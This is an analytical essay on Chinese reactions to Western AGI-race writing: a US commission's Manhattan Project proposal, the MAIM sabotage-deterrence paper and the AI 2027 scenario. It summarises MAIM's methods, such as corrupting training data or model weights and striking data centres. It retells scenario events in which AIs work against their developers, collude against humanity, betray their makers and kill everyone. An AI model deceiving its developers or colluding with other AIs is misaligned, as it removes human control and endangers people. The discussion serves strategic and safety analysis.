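The commission's recommendation seems to have drawn even less public response. A Chinese-language search for 曼哈顿计划 (Manhattan Project) together with 通用人工智能 (AGI) found no official statement, state-media article or scholarly paper that answered it. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single search, many Chinese authors write "AGI" in Latin letters, and a spokesperson could have condemned the whole annual report without mentioning the recommendation. Still, if the proposal had really alarmed people who publish, some sign of it should have been fairly easy to find.

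Chinese ministries do answer American statements about AI when a Chinese company could be harmed. On July 27, 2026, after American officials threatened to investigate and sanction Chinese companies for copying American models, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) accused Washington of turning technology and trade into political weapons. Unlike the commission, which could only ask Congress for a programme, those officials could carry out their threat.

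### Would an American project wake Beijing?

Critics of the Manhattan Project idea often argue that if the Chinese government is not trying to build AGI, a large American state project might persuade it to start. The United States would then lose some of the lead the project was meant to protect.

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, discussed this with people he met on a two-week trip to China. He came away thinking that Chinese AI developers were very competent but lacked money and political backing. When he asked what might make the government take AGI seriously, most people said they didn't know. One suggestion was that a high-profile American state project would do it fastest, especially if its stated goal was American dominance. Todd concluded that anyone who wants to preserve the American lead should keep quiet and hope that Beijing stays uninterested. He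 thought that if Washington went ahead with such a project anyway, it would need much stricter export controls.

The physicist and podcaster Steve Hsu gave a similar account after visiting Beijing and Shanghai in 2024, according to a comment by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern on Lovely's article. In Gwern's retelling, Hsu reported that Chinese science avoids daring leaps but is excellent at following up once the government sets a clear target. He also reported that nobody was interested in an AI arms race, because China could let the Americans spend the money, copy whatever worked and sell it more cheaply.

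Gwern attributed the indifference to apathy, but a reply in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower* quotes Hsu as saying that people in China felt a "quiet confidence" that nothing the United States did could stop the country's rise, including in AI. Apathetic officials might need a shock to make them act, but confident ones might think their current policy is working and see an American project as a waste of American money.

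Gwern imagines that the United States builds AGI a year or two before anyone else, and that China, now knowing it can be done, declares a national emergency and starts copying. Gwern asks what Washington would do with its lead, and lists options such as sabotage, air strikes, selling China a licence, or enjoying the economic growth. Aschenbrenner's answer is to use the lead to impose a settlement, which works only if a year or two of superintelligence produces an overwhelming military advantage. If the advantage turns out to be smaller, the United States will have started a race and gained very little by being first.

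Todd's evidence for the claim about Beijing is weak. It comes from two weeks of informal conversations, in which he heard one suggestion that supports his conclusion and a lot of "don't know". Another visitor, the host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, admits that the people he met on a trip of similar length were mostly English speakers, who form a distinct social class in China. Todd's contacts may have been unusual in the same way. Congress has not funded the project the commission asked for, and even well-placed people can be wrong about how their government would react if it did. His evidence also concerns an actual project. Nobody he quotes said that an essay or a recommendation would have the same effect, and the apparent silence in China after November 2024 suggests that it did not.

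Some evidence in the commission's own chapter supports Todd's view. The chapter says that Chinese technology drives have often grown out of a fear of domination by more advanced foreign powers, citing the programme that built China's atomic bomb in 1964 as one example. It also says that American export controls sped up the development of China's chip industry. It adds that Chinese commentators called it a "Sputnik moment" when Google's AlphaGo program beat the country's best Go player in May 2017. The State Council published its AI plan two months later.

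Chinese officials had very probably begun work on a plan that large before the AlphaGo match. If anything impressed them, it was a machine that could beat a champion, and no American government project had built it. On that reading, impressive American models could prompt Beijing to act even if Congress did nothing.

This is more or less Aschenbrenner's own view. He expects the Party to notice AGI when AI begins to automate software engineering, company revenues soar and trillion-dollar computing clusters are built. Keeping quiet would then gain little time, because nobody can hide a boom of that size. Other Americans say the race has already begun. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) identifies those lessons as talent and steady research funding. But a government can fund research steadily for decades without believing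 that AGI is near. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarised discussions in which specialists warned against treating the competition as a symmetrical race, since China puts more weight on AI Plus.

Two of the commissioners defended their proposal to Axios in February 2025, shortly after DeepSeek surprised American investors. Randall Schriver said he would worry more about an America "asleep at the switch" while China pulled ahead than about a lack of regulation. Michael Kuiken, who had put the idea to the commission, acknowledged that AGI carried risks but said he would rather the American government have it than the Chinese government. He had told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies for a warning.

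Kuiken's argument is better than Helberg's because it doesn't depend on proof that China is racing. If AGI is as powerful as the commission believes, waiting for proof could mean waiting too long. But Chinese officials can reason the same way, and with less guesswork, because the American proposal is public. If they did, they would start work on AGI without waiting to see whether Congress funded the proposal.

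## March 2025: A proposal for deterrence by sabotage and its few Chinese readers

In March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They reasoned that if the Chinese government expected the United States to build superintelligence, it would not have to race and could instead try to sabotage the American project.

American and European specialists have argued about the idea since. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls it probably the most widely discussed answer to the danger that a race to superintelligence will end in war. The proposal has had few known readers in China.

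### How the threat is supposed to work

The theory considers how a government that is behind in the AI race would respond to a rival's progress. Suppose an American project is close to superintelligence. If the Americans keep control of it, they may soon have weapons that no other country can counter, and perhaps a way to disarm China's nuclear force. If they lose control, the superintelligence threatens both countries. Because either outcome is bad for China, Hendrycks and colleagues expect Beijing to act before the project reaches superintelligence.

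The fear is that even a small American lead could grow very quickly through what the paper calls an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves and each generation designs the next. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in the United States, later defended the theory with his colleague Adam Khoja in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that a country that reached an intelligence recursion first might leave the other far behind, even if it had been only a few months ahead.

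Sabotage can start quietly, with spies finding out where the project is and how far it has got. Insiders or hackers then corrupt the training data or the model's weights so that the finished system performs poorly. Training runs are hard to predict even without interference, so the developers may mistake the damage for an ordinary bug. If covert sabotage fails, the attacker can more openly target the data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

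Hendrycks and Khoja think the developers could do little to prevent sabotage in the near term. Large data centres are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat, the companies' security is lax, and the best chips come from a fragile supply chain. Better protection would take time and money away from the race.

Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens to stop a project while it is still under way. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The example explains the mechanism well but would probably not reassure anyone in Beijing, because it involves a strong state disabling a weaker one's programme and the threat is not mutual.

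Without safeguards, such a standoff could easily go wrong. If both governments know the escalation steps in advance, a cyberattack on a training run is less likely to be mistaken for the start of a general war. Hendrycks and colleagues also want each side to improve its cyber weapons, because a government that can corrupt a model has less reason to bomb the data centre. They want each side to use its power to sabotage as leverage to demand inspections, which would help it tell whether a data centre is being used to seek dominance or to run a public chatbot.

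### Which claim needs Chinese readers

The paper makes two claims that readers have often confused. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, calls them descriptive and normative MAIM. Descriptive MAIM is the prediction that the threat of sabotage will keep the United States from building superintelligence alone. Normative MAIM is the recommendation that governments strengthen this standoff, because slow progress under mutual threat is safer than the alternatives.

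The paper presents the standoff as already in place. In their TIME op-ed, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt are a little more cautious. They expect MAIM to become the default "as nations wake up to this possibility", which implies that some had not yet done so.

For the prediction to come true, Chinese officials must fear American superintelligence, but they needn't have read about MAIM. Their own scientists or spies could alarm them, or they could try the American models themselves. As long as the United States is ahead, people in Washington most need to hear about sabotage, because they have to hold back. If China were ahead, its leaders would need to hear the warning too.

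The recommendation needs Chinese readers, or at least Chinese officials who have heard the idea from someone. Hendrycks and colleagues write that each side's readiness to sabotage has to be common knowledge, meaning that each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Their escalation ladder can't prevent a misunderstanding in Beijing if officials there don't know about it.

This puts supporters of MAIM at odds with Benjamin Todd, who advised Americans to keep quiet and hope that Beijing stays uninterested in AGI. Delaney's list of policies for anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race includes making China more aware of the risks and more concerned about them.

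### Six articles and an unnamed institute

AI Frontiers found only six Chinese articles on the paper, fewer than half as many as on *Situational Awareness*. The articles still probably reached hundreds of thousands of readers, and the financial sites that covered the other Western essays covered this one too. Hendrycks is the editor-in-chief of AI Frontiers, and his center funds it, but this probably did not bias the count much, since his own paper came last. According to AI Frontiers, the sensitive topic and an audience with little interest in geopolitics may explain both the low number and the cuts to the other essays.

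The most interesting reader in the count, for a study of strategists, was a state-backed think tank, but AI Frontiers does not name the institute or describe what it wrote. "Discussed" could mean anything from a paragraph in a digest of foreign reports to a detailed reply. The institute's identity also matters, because one that advises the security ministries would be much closer to any decision about sabotage than one that studies industrial policy.

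Five Chinese-language web searches found neither the think tank's text nor any named Chinese strategist who had responded to MAIM. The text presumably exists, so the searches missed at least one discussion and may well have missed others. Some Chinese institutes also write for officials rather than the public.

At least one Chinese institute noticed MAIM, but whether anyone there drew a strategic conclusion from it is unknown. The available evidence therefore doesn't establish that Chinese strategists rejected it. A counter-proposal, or a complaint that Americans were openly discussing attacks on Chinese data centres, would have been easier to find than a summary, because other writers would probably have repeated it.

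The lack of a complaint is a little surprising, because MAIM threatens Chinese projects as much as American ones, and Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to be better at disabling them. A Chinese author looking for proof of hostile intent could have quoted the passages on cyberattacks almost verbatim. Perhaps nobody in the right position read that far, or perhaps the paper's criticism of an American bid for monopoly made it a poor target.

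### What Delaney's estimate assumes about Beijing

Delaney, who had earlier criticised MAIM together with Peter Wildeford, has tried to put numbers on the prediction. He assumes for simplicity that the United States leads, and then needs the following to happen:

- China comes to expect that American superintelligence would almost totally disempower it, either by bringing down the Communist Party or by ending China's position as a great power. He gives this about 70%.
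- China, believing this, carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. He gives this about 60%.
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war. He gives this about 60% as well.

Each later figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so Delaney can multiply the three to get about 25% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252). His first figure is a forecast of what the Chinese leadership will believe, whether or not the belief is correct. He expects Chinese awareness to grow as the effects of AI become more visible, so six articles in 2025 and early 2026 do not refute the forecast.

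But he also gives reasons for doubt. One is that influential people in China seem more likely than those in America to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If the chance that the leadership accepts the danger is only 0.3, the product is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 11%. Nobody has measured this belief, and 0.3 is only an illustration, but it shows that MAIM could fail most of the time because Beijing did not see the need for sabotage in time, without anyone there deciding against it.

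Even if Chinese leaders were certain to believe in the danger, the same calculation would give only 36% (0.6 × 0.6). Convincing Beijing would help the theory, but the outcome would still depend mostly on China's fear of escalation and America's willingness to run risks.

These calculations hold the other two figures constant, which may be too generous when belief is weak. A leadership that accepted the danger late and reluctantly would have less time to prepare an attack, and officials who still had doubts would argue against missiles. If so, the second figure would fall along with the first, bringing the result below 11%.

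The confidence that Steve Hsu reported from Beijing and Shanghai is also relevant. Delaney lists China's hope of catching up quickly as a reason it might not attack. That hope probably matters before the question of an attack arises, because people who expect to copy American models within months do not expect the United States to disempower them.

### What China can see, and where it would draw the line

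To act in time, Beijing would have to know when an American project had become dangerous. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either government could know this. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things for states to count but may be poor measures of progress. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because much of the advance came from better algorithms.

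Arnold thinks China can monitor American AI work more easily than the United States can monitor China's, because American labs are poorly defended and American society is open. Interpreting what it sees would be harder. He imagines American analysts seeing China stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistaking this for a bid for superintelligence. Chinese analysts could make the same mistake about huge American data centres, because most would look much the same from outside whether they were used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model.

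Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would improve visibility. They are right about the first point, but a government accepts foreign inspectors only if it already thinks the danger is serious. Inspections could therefore correct Chinese misperceptions only if Chinese officials already recognized the danger.

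Wildeford, Delaney and another critic, David Abecassis, had questioned whether powerful states would have the foresight to consider such aggressive measures. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence services spy on rivals' technology even when little is at stake, and that "we should assume" Chinese analysts are just as alert as American ones to the strategic importance of AI. The first point is convincing. The second may be a sensible assumption for a cautious American planner, but it is not evidence about China. As Delaney points out, it is easier to steal a lab's plans than to predict how an unprecedented technology will change the balance of power.

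Abecassis also worries that if a recursion takes days or weeks, China might learn of it too late to act. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. That should be long enough for spies who already know what to look for, but perhaps not for a leadership that must first change its view of what AI is.

Spying causes a further problem, because an agent who reports on an American lab's progress could also copy its model. Delaney thinks anyone who favours MAIM should not want American labs to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, since China needs to be able to see what they are doing. Aschenbrenner wanted the labs secured against Chinese spies. A Chinese reader who knew both texts could not tell from them which policy to expect from Washington.

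The dispute over red lines is about what would count as going too far. A nuclear attack is a clear event, but AI improves by degrees, and Delaney notes that the United States could expand its computing power in steps too small to provoke a response. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as a red line. They add that deterrence often works without a precise line. Their example is American generals, who suggest that a severe enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response but don't specify how severe.

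They concede that a threshold such as "AGI" would be useless. It would be even worse in Chinese, where the usual term also suggests a broadly useful industrial tool, so a government that used it as a threshold might be threatening to bomb something it was also promoting.

Their case for vagueness works better for the American generals than for China. Foreign governments may not know exactly how bad a cyberattack on the American grid would have to be to cross Washington's limit, but they know a limit exists because American officers have said so. No Chinese official is known to have said that American superintelligence would justify sabotage, so an American president could reasonably conclude that China has no such limit. If Beijing did announce one, Delaney warns, Washington might not believe it, since China has issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence.

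As a last resort, Hendrycks and Khoja would use the first small attacks to send the message. This could work with an open cyberattack, but it is poorly suited to the covert sabotage that the original paper favours, because engineers who mistake it for a bug will fix it and carry on.

### Deterrence in Chinese

A Chinese strategist who read about MAIM would probably think about it in terms of 威慑 (*weishe*), the usual translation of "deterrence". Its two characters suggest power and the fear it causes. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook edited by Peng Guangqian and Yao Youzhi of the Academy of Military Sciences and available in English since 2005, gives 威慑 two purposes: to stop an opponent from doing something, and to make an opponent do something. In American theory, only the first is deterrence, and Schelling called the second "compellence".

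Chinese scholars who work with Western nuclear theory may use the Chinese word for deterrence more narrowly. But the wider sense fits a part of MAIM that its English name doesn't convey. Threatening sabotage to prevent a bid for dominance is deterrence, but using the same threat to make the other side admit inspectors is compellence. American authors can present the whole arrangement as defensive, while a reader used to the military textbook would notice that some of it is pressure on China to open its data centres.

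Chinese work on AI and strategic stability from the same period starts with weapons. In the month that MAIM appeared, Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao, two scholars in Shanghai, published *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability* in a Chinese international relations journal. They see a threat in an American weapons programme rather than in an American essay. Ding and Jiang (2025) argue that Washington is letting AI spread from conventional into nuclear forces to preserve its hegemony, and they expect this to make pre-emptive nuclear strikes more tempting and an arms race harder to control. They want China to strengthen its own military AI while also promoting international rules and looking for common ground with the United States.

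Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University come closer to the theory behind MAIM. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Crossing the trap of the nuclear analogy"), Su and Jia (2025) criticise the habit of treating AI like nuclear technology. Their main example is a 2023 article by Henry Kissinger and the Harvard scholar Graham Allison. They also cite a late April 2025 European commentary on nuclear experts and AI, so they were still reading new Western work weeks after Hendrycks and colleagues published.

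Su and Jia argue that AI resembles solar power more than nuclear power, because it develops through open sharing and gets its value from many different uses, so central control is a poor fit for it. They add that nuclear regulators understand the dangers but may not know where they are, whereas nobody can say in advance what the dangers of AI will be, a condition they call "common ignorance" (共同无知). They also write that nuclear rivals know what they are competing over and where to stop, while AI rivals compete across many fields without an agreed "risk bottom line" (风险底线).

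Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that they use the nuclear parallel only to explain the idea and that their case rests on features of AI itself. That is a fair reply to the complaint about analogies, but it doesn't address the missing bottom line, a problem that is close to the Western objection about red lines and doesn't depend on the nuclear parallel. Su and Jia also object to treating the contest as a repeat of the Cold War between two powers, which leaves out everyone else.

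Qi Haotian of Peking University has written most directly about deterrence. His article *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism") classifies international relations over AI by how large a risk is and how easily people can identify it (祁 [Qi], 2025). Qi argues that states that judge the same risk differently will also differ in how willing they are to cooperate and what precautions they take, which makes friction more likely. Delaney's first figure concerns such a gap, between what Americans fear from superintelligence and what Chinese leaders fear.

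Qi turned to nuclear weapons in a June 2026 essay, published in English in a collection from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The center runs a Track 2 dialogue (unofficial talks between scholars and former officials) with the Brookings Institution in Washington. Qi was therefore writing at least partly for Americans, although the center also does research for Chinese ministries.

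He argues that AI could help the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces, so that eliminating the other's ability to retaliate becomes "both a possibility and a temptation". The weaker side might then feel that it had to use its weapons or lose them. He presumably has China in mind as the weaker side, since it has far fewer warheads than the United States. He thinks promises not to use nuclear weapons first would help.

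Qi also describes how two countries can "win the race but lose security". Each sees the other's new systems as pressure and spends more to catch up, and both end up less safe. He thinks this is worse than an ordinary security dilemma, because both sides hope the technology will change things in their favour, rather than only wanting to protect what they have. Hendrycks and colleagues would agree with nearly all of this. But Qi does not mention MAIM, and he could have reached these conclusions from nuclear strategy alone, so the similarity is not evidence that he had read the American paper.

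One of Qi's remedies would fit badly with MAIM. He proposes a channel through which the two governments could quickly check whether a dangerous AI anomaly is real, faked or spreading, and share how confident they are about who caused it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on knowing who carried out an attack, and its quieter methods work best when the victim suspects nothing. A government that had just corrupted a rival's model would have to lie through Qi's channel or admit the sabotage.

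In the same collection, Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Tsinghua center, calls for the two countries to agree on red lines for AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. But he considers these weapons too sensitive for much mutual transparency in the near term, and writes that problems of verification and trust make arms control talks even harder. If Chinese officials came to see the largest AI projects as equally sensitive, they would have the same reasons to refuse the inspections that MAIM needs.

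## April 2025: How Chinese media retold "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, came out on April 3, 2025, about a month after the paper on MAIM. It tells the race to superintelligence as a story with two endings. Chinese tech media summarised it within a day, often leaving China out. A small study of those first days gives unusually detailed evidence of how a Western text reached Chinese readers, but it found only commentators and no strategists.

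### China in the scenario

"AI 2027" follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. Kokotajlo and colleagues invented DeepCent to avoid singling out DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba or another Chinese company with a strong AGI project.

In *AI 2027*, China's leader distrusts software companies and would rather support factories. By mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain. Hawks in the Party then warn him that he can't ignore the race any longer, and he starts to nationalise AI research. The best researchers gradually join a group led by DeepCent, and most new chips go to a guarded site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Alexander's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, has China waking up to the race later, around the beginning of 2027.

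In "AI 2027", China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2, in February 2027. It uses an insider's password to get into about 25 servers and copies around 4% of the model from each, all in less than two hours. The American president responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has already disconnected the site from outside networks. Hendrycks and colleagues had argued that sabotage would hold a rival back, but it fails in this scenario. A Chinese planner reading this might decide to move the country's AI computers to a protected site early.

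The story also shows China asking for a deal. In August 2027 its diplomats propose arms control without success, while the Pentagon draws up plans to attack Chinese data centres. In the "race" ending, Chinese safety researchers frighten the General Secretary so badly that he offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders tell the president they see no reason to stop when they are winning, and he agrees. The Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, later makes a pact with its American rival against the people of both countries. In 2030 the AI that the two designed together kills everyone with a biological weapon.

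In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, the Americans shut down their dangerous model and build one that obeys them. DeepCent-2 secretly betrays its Chinese makers in exchange for a share of the resources in space. Around 2030, AI systems sabotage the Party's attempts to suppress pro-democracy protests. A bloodless coup and elections follow, and countries join a world government that the United States clearly controls.

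Both endings are disasters for the Chinese Communist Party. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't recommend either, and in a footnote to *AI 2027* they deny trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. An official in Beijing who took the story seriously could still conclude either that China should seek a treaty early, before it falls behind and Washington loses interest, or that it should start its national project sooner than it does in the story.

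### Nine items in Chinese

*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* describes one news article, one forum thread, two videos and five posts on blogs and similar sites. The researchers searched Chinese news sites, video platforms, forums, microblogs and personal blogs, and used the AI search tool Deep Research to find more coverage. They concentrated on April 4 to 7.

This collection is useful but not representative. It favours people who write quickly, and would miss a scholar at a military academy who took a month to respond. The items also aren't independent. Several give the forecast's length as 76 pages when it is 71, so their writers probably copied from one another.

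The two videos were on Bilibili, a site similar to YouTube. In one, a presenter called 7okis accurately explained most of the early scenes involving China, even though some viewers might have disliked them. The presenter skipped the protests of 2030, though, and left out the race ending, telling viewers to look it up. This looks like self-censorship by someone who had a fairly clear idea of the limits and thought it was safe to mention Chinese spying but not the fall of the Party.

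The other video was the first 46 minutes of a three-hour podcast with Kokotajlo and Alexander, with Chinese subtitles. The researchers suspect censorship here too, because the missing part includes a section called "Race with China". But the missing part also includes a section on whether superintelligence could transform science, which is not a particularly sensitive topic. The subtitler may simply have stopped after 46 minutes.

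The five written posts varied just as much:

- An account on the microblog Weibo with ties to Peking University presented the scenario as a serious projection. It mentioned briefly that the US-China race makes slowing down difficult.
- Yumiok, a small website, gave the technical milestones and didn't mention China.
- Liu Pangpang, writing on Tencent News, called the forecast scare-mongering (唬人) but worth reading. He kept the line about China waking up in mid-2026, joked that it had perhaps woken up already, and cut the rest of the rivalry.
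- Liu Wei's personal blog covered the theft and the Chinese AI's betrayal of its makers, while calling China "East Big" (东大), a light disguise. The blog runs on WordPress, which is hard to use from mainland China, so Liu may live elsewhere.
- A post on the site Juejin covered nearly everything, under the label of science fiction.

Liu Pangpang's joke about China's awakening to AGI is slight evidence against a general ban, because Tencent's news site published it. Tencent is one of China's largest companies and has strong reasons to obey the censors.

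### AI Era's timeline

AI Era published the news article on WeChat less than a day after the scenario's release. The headline described a "doomsday timeline" in which superintelligence takes over the world in 2027 and humans become NPCs, the background characters of a video game. Two mainstream sites, Sina Finance and The Paper (澎湃新闻), then carried the article. AI Era therefore decided what to cut in all three places, though the two sites did choose to run the result.

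The article began with a timeline that the study translates in full. Here are some of its entries beside the original ones:

| Date | *AI 2027* | AI Era's timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI helps OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster | Programming becomes automated |
| Mid-2026 | China wakes up and begins to centralise its research | No entry |
| January 2027 | OpenBrain is training Agent-2 | No entry |
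| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2, and the United States retaliates | No entry |
| March 2027 | Breakthroughs produce Agent-3 | A breakthrough, and the birth of Agent-2 |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain announces AGI and releases a cheap version | AGI arrives |
| August 2027 | Washington considers both a treaty and strikes on Chinese data centres | No entry |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 surpasses human researchers, and OpenBrain catches it working against the company | Agent-4 surpasses human researchers |
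| December 2027 | Agent-5 gains power in what is probably the last month when humans could keep control | Agent-5 gains power, and humans have a few months left |

AI Era also wrongly has Agent-2 appear in March, which would have left China nothing to steal in February. This was probably an accident. The March entry in "AI 2027" describes thousands of copies of Agent-2 doing the research that leads to Agent-3, and a hurried writer could easily have confused the two models.

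In the version with the race ending, "AI 2027" has 17 dated entries up to December 2027, and AI Era kept eight. It dropped both entries with China in their titles, which could be chance, since a random selection of eight would omit both about 26% of the time. But it also dropped the entries on American national security (May 2027), geopolitics (August) and government oversight (October), and a random selection would omit all five only about 2% of the time. The 2% is only a rough guide, because such patterns are easy to find after the fact. Still, AI Era seems to have removed governments in general, and China along with them.

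The writer almost certainly knew about the forecast's Chinese parts, because the article ends by citing critics such as the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, whose column opens with Chinese spies. Readers in Malaysia could find that column the same day in The Star, under the title *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025).

It's less clear that fear explains the cuts. A columnist for Taiwan's *Business Weekly* posted the magazine's summary of the forecast under the study. The summary describes the danger of companies and governments racing each other, but doesn't mention DeepCent or the theft. China comes up only because Kokotajlo had correctly predicted American limits on chip exports. Mainland censors have no power over a Taiwanese magazine. If a writer in Taipei could leave out China's role in the scenario to keep a column short and readable, a tech editor in Beijing might have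 done so for the same reason. But the *Business Weekly* piece was a profile of Kokotajlo and didn't claim to give the scenario's timeline, whereas AI Era's did.

### The argument on Zhihu

The most informative Chinese response was a thread on Zhihu, where someone asked on April 4 what people thought of the predictions. It had at least 36 answers and 155,480 views when the researchers recorded it. They describe audience engagement as low across all nine items. That fits the videos (105 and 844 views) and the Juejin post (24 views), but not the Zhihu thread, and they had no readership figures for the AI Era article.

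Zhihu users openly discussed the race, the chip controls and China's role. They can't have learned about these from AI Era's timeline, and some also referred to Aschenbrenner and Amodei, so they probably knew the English originals.

A user named Hu Yiming placed "AI 2027" in an "AGI Manhattan Consensus" around OpenAI. Hu accepted that AI might advance quickly, but questioned the scenario's assumptions about how hard it is to control. Hu also warned against developing AGI behind closed doors and criticised the scenario's treatment of China, especially over semiconductors. Another user, Zhang Shengwu, thought political instability and human behaviour could disrupt the timeline. A third, Arima Kana, took the forecast more seriously than most because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had held up well.

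Many users objected to China's role as the villain. One asked why former OpenAI employees hate China when, by that user's figure, Chinese immigrants make up 28% of the company. Some wanted Beijing to take a harder line with the United States or "reunite with Taiwan". Others dismissed the scenario as "semi-science fiction" and suspected it was meant to influence American policy.

That suspicion was partly reasonable. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they aimed to predict accurately, but they also hoped to start a conversation about how to steer towards a better future. People in Washington did read the scenario, including Vice President JD Vance, who told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had. This doesn't mean that they wanted a harder policy towards China. In their story, the race leads the Americans to ignore signs that their own AI is dangerous.

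Many of these users read the text as a threat, or at least as an insult. None of the answers that the study reports discusses the Chinese offer of a pause, the part of the story closest to a coordination signal, though the study doesn't summarise every answer. A reader who commented on the study thought the theft of model weights in the story made this kind of reaction likely. According to the comment, Chinese readers see the passages on the theft, take the whole thing for more "China bad" noise, and stop reading before they reach the argument about the race. The commenter thought the story would have gone over better if China had competed with good models of its own, especially after DeepSeek. This is one person's opinion, but it fits the complaints on Zhihu.

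The cuts may also have made it easier for readers of AI Era's version to consider whether AI systems might escape human control, because it contained no national insult for them to react to. But those readers would have missed why nobody in the story stops in time.

### "A science fiction article"

The Juejin post, titled "AI 2027: A Science Fiction Article", was short, but the researchers consider it the most faithful of the nine retellings. It covered China's ambitions, the theft of the model, Taiwan and both endings, and explained that competition leads both countries to neglect safety.

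They think the label let the author get away with all this. That could be right, since an author commits to less in a story than in a forecast. But the post had only 24 views by April 18, so it hardly needed protection, and the Zhihu thread stayed up without a label like this while drawing more than 6,000 times as many views. The author may have thought the scenario was science fiction, as several Zhihu users did.

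Whatever the motive, labeling the post as fiction would make a strategist less likely to draw conclusions from it. A planner looking for evidence about American intentions would have little reason to open it.

### Censorship as an indicator

Western governments would like to know whether China's leaders have begun to take AGI seriously. The study proposes censorship as one way to find out. If the leadership came to regard AGI as a critical matter of national security, the researchers would expect three changes:

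- more consistent blocking of foreign AGI forecasts, particularly those about rivalry with China
- tighter control of discussion inside China, with less variety in what people may say
- official messages about China's AI capabilities and ambitions

In April 2025, people in mainland China could open the *AI 2027* website without a VPN, even though it describes a coup against the Party. This lack of censorship has been read as a possible sign that AGI is not yet a high priority.

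Whether China blocks the "AI 2027" website is worth watching, but we can infer very little from the fact that it had not yet been blocked. The researchers themselves point out that Chinese censors care most about content that could mobilise large numbers of people, and a long English forecast is unlikely to do that. One commenter says that China's firewall works from a list of banned sites and often takes months to add even popular new ones, and the website was then only a few days or weeks old.

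A rough calculation shows how weak the evidence is. Suppose the chance that censors would leave such an obscure site unblocked is 95% if the leadership didn't care about AGI, and 80% if it cared a great deal. Someone who thought the two equally likely should, on learning that the site was unblocked, lower the chance that the leadership cares from 50% to about 46% (0.80 ÷ 1.75). These percentages are invented, but the result will be similar whenever low readership alone is enough to explain why the censors did nothing.

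A block would also be hard to interpret. One version of the scenario ends with mass protests and the overthrow of the Chinese government, which censors would have reason to block even if it had nothing to do with AI. Blocking a dry technical forecast of AGI that didn't mention China would be more revealing.

The researchers list four possible sources for AI Era's cuts: a cautious author, an editor, the publisher's guidelines, or an order from above. Only an order would reveal much about what the leadership thinks, and readers can't tell from the article which source was responsible. An order about this text seems unlikely, because AI Era published within a day and Zhihu accepted its thread as a trending post instead of deleting it. A standing rule about US-China relations is quite possible, but it could be years old and have nothing to do with AGI.

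### Have the changes appeared since?

Mainland readers could still access the Western texts that AI Frontiers checked for its 2026 count. There is no public report that Beijing has since blocked *AI 2027*, though nobody seems to test the site regularly.

It is harder to say whether control of domestic discussion has tightened. Some outlets in that count wrote openly about the rivalry, which is evidence against a single approved version. But AI Frontiers didn't repeat the earlier search on the same platforms, so it could easily have missed a modest tightening.

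In August 2025, according to Caixin Global's *Year in Review* (2026), the State Council set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI in six key sectors by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, with a mature "intelligent economy" by 2035. These targets measure how widely people use AI, and a government could meet them without AGI. Caixin Global also describes Tencent and Alibaba adding DeepSeek's open models to their cloud services while speeding up work on their own models. In "AI 2027", by contrast, the state merges the researchers of such companies into one project.

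China also presents itself abroad as an open, multilateral leader in AI. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told the German broadcaster DW that this positioning began before the second Trump administration, and that China is "certainly not" pursuing AI dominance. Beijing published its ambitions in the 2017 AI plan, years before anyone proposed watching for such announcements as a sign that its view of AGI had changed. Another announcement could show a change only if it mentioned AGI or treated AI as a matter of survival.

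## September 2025 to June 2026: Chinese scholars' own accounts of the AGI race

Tech journalists and forum users produced nearly all the known Chinese reactions to "AI 2027". From September 2025, some international relations scholars published their own accounts of why Americans want AGI and what China should do instead. The two fullest are by Di Dongsheng and Lu Chuanying. Neither mentions Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks or Kokotajlo, and the only American strategy both name is the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

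### Di Dongsheng on immortals and craftsmen

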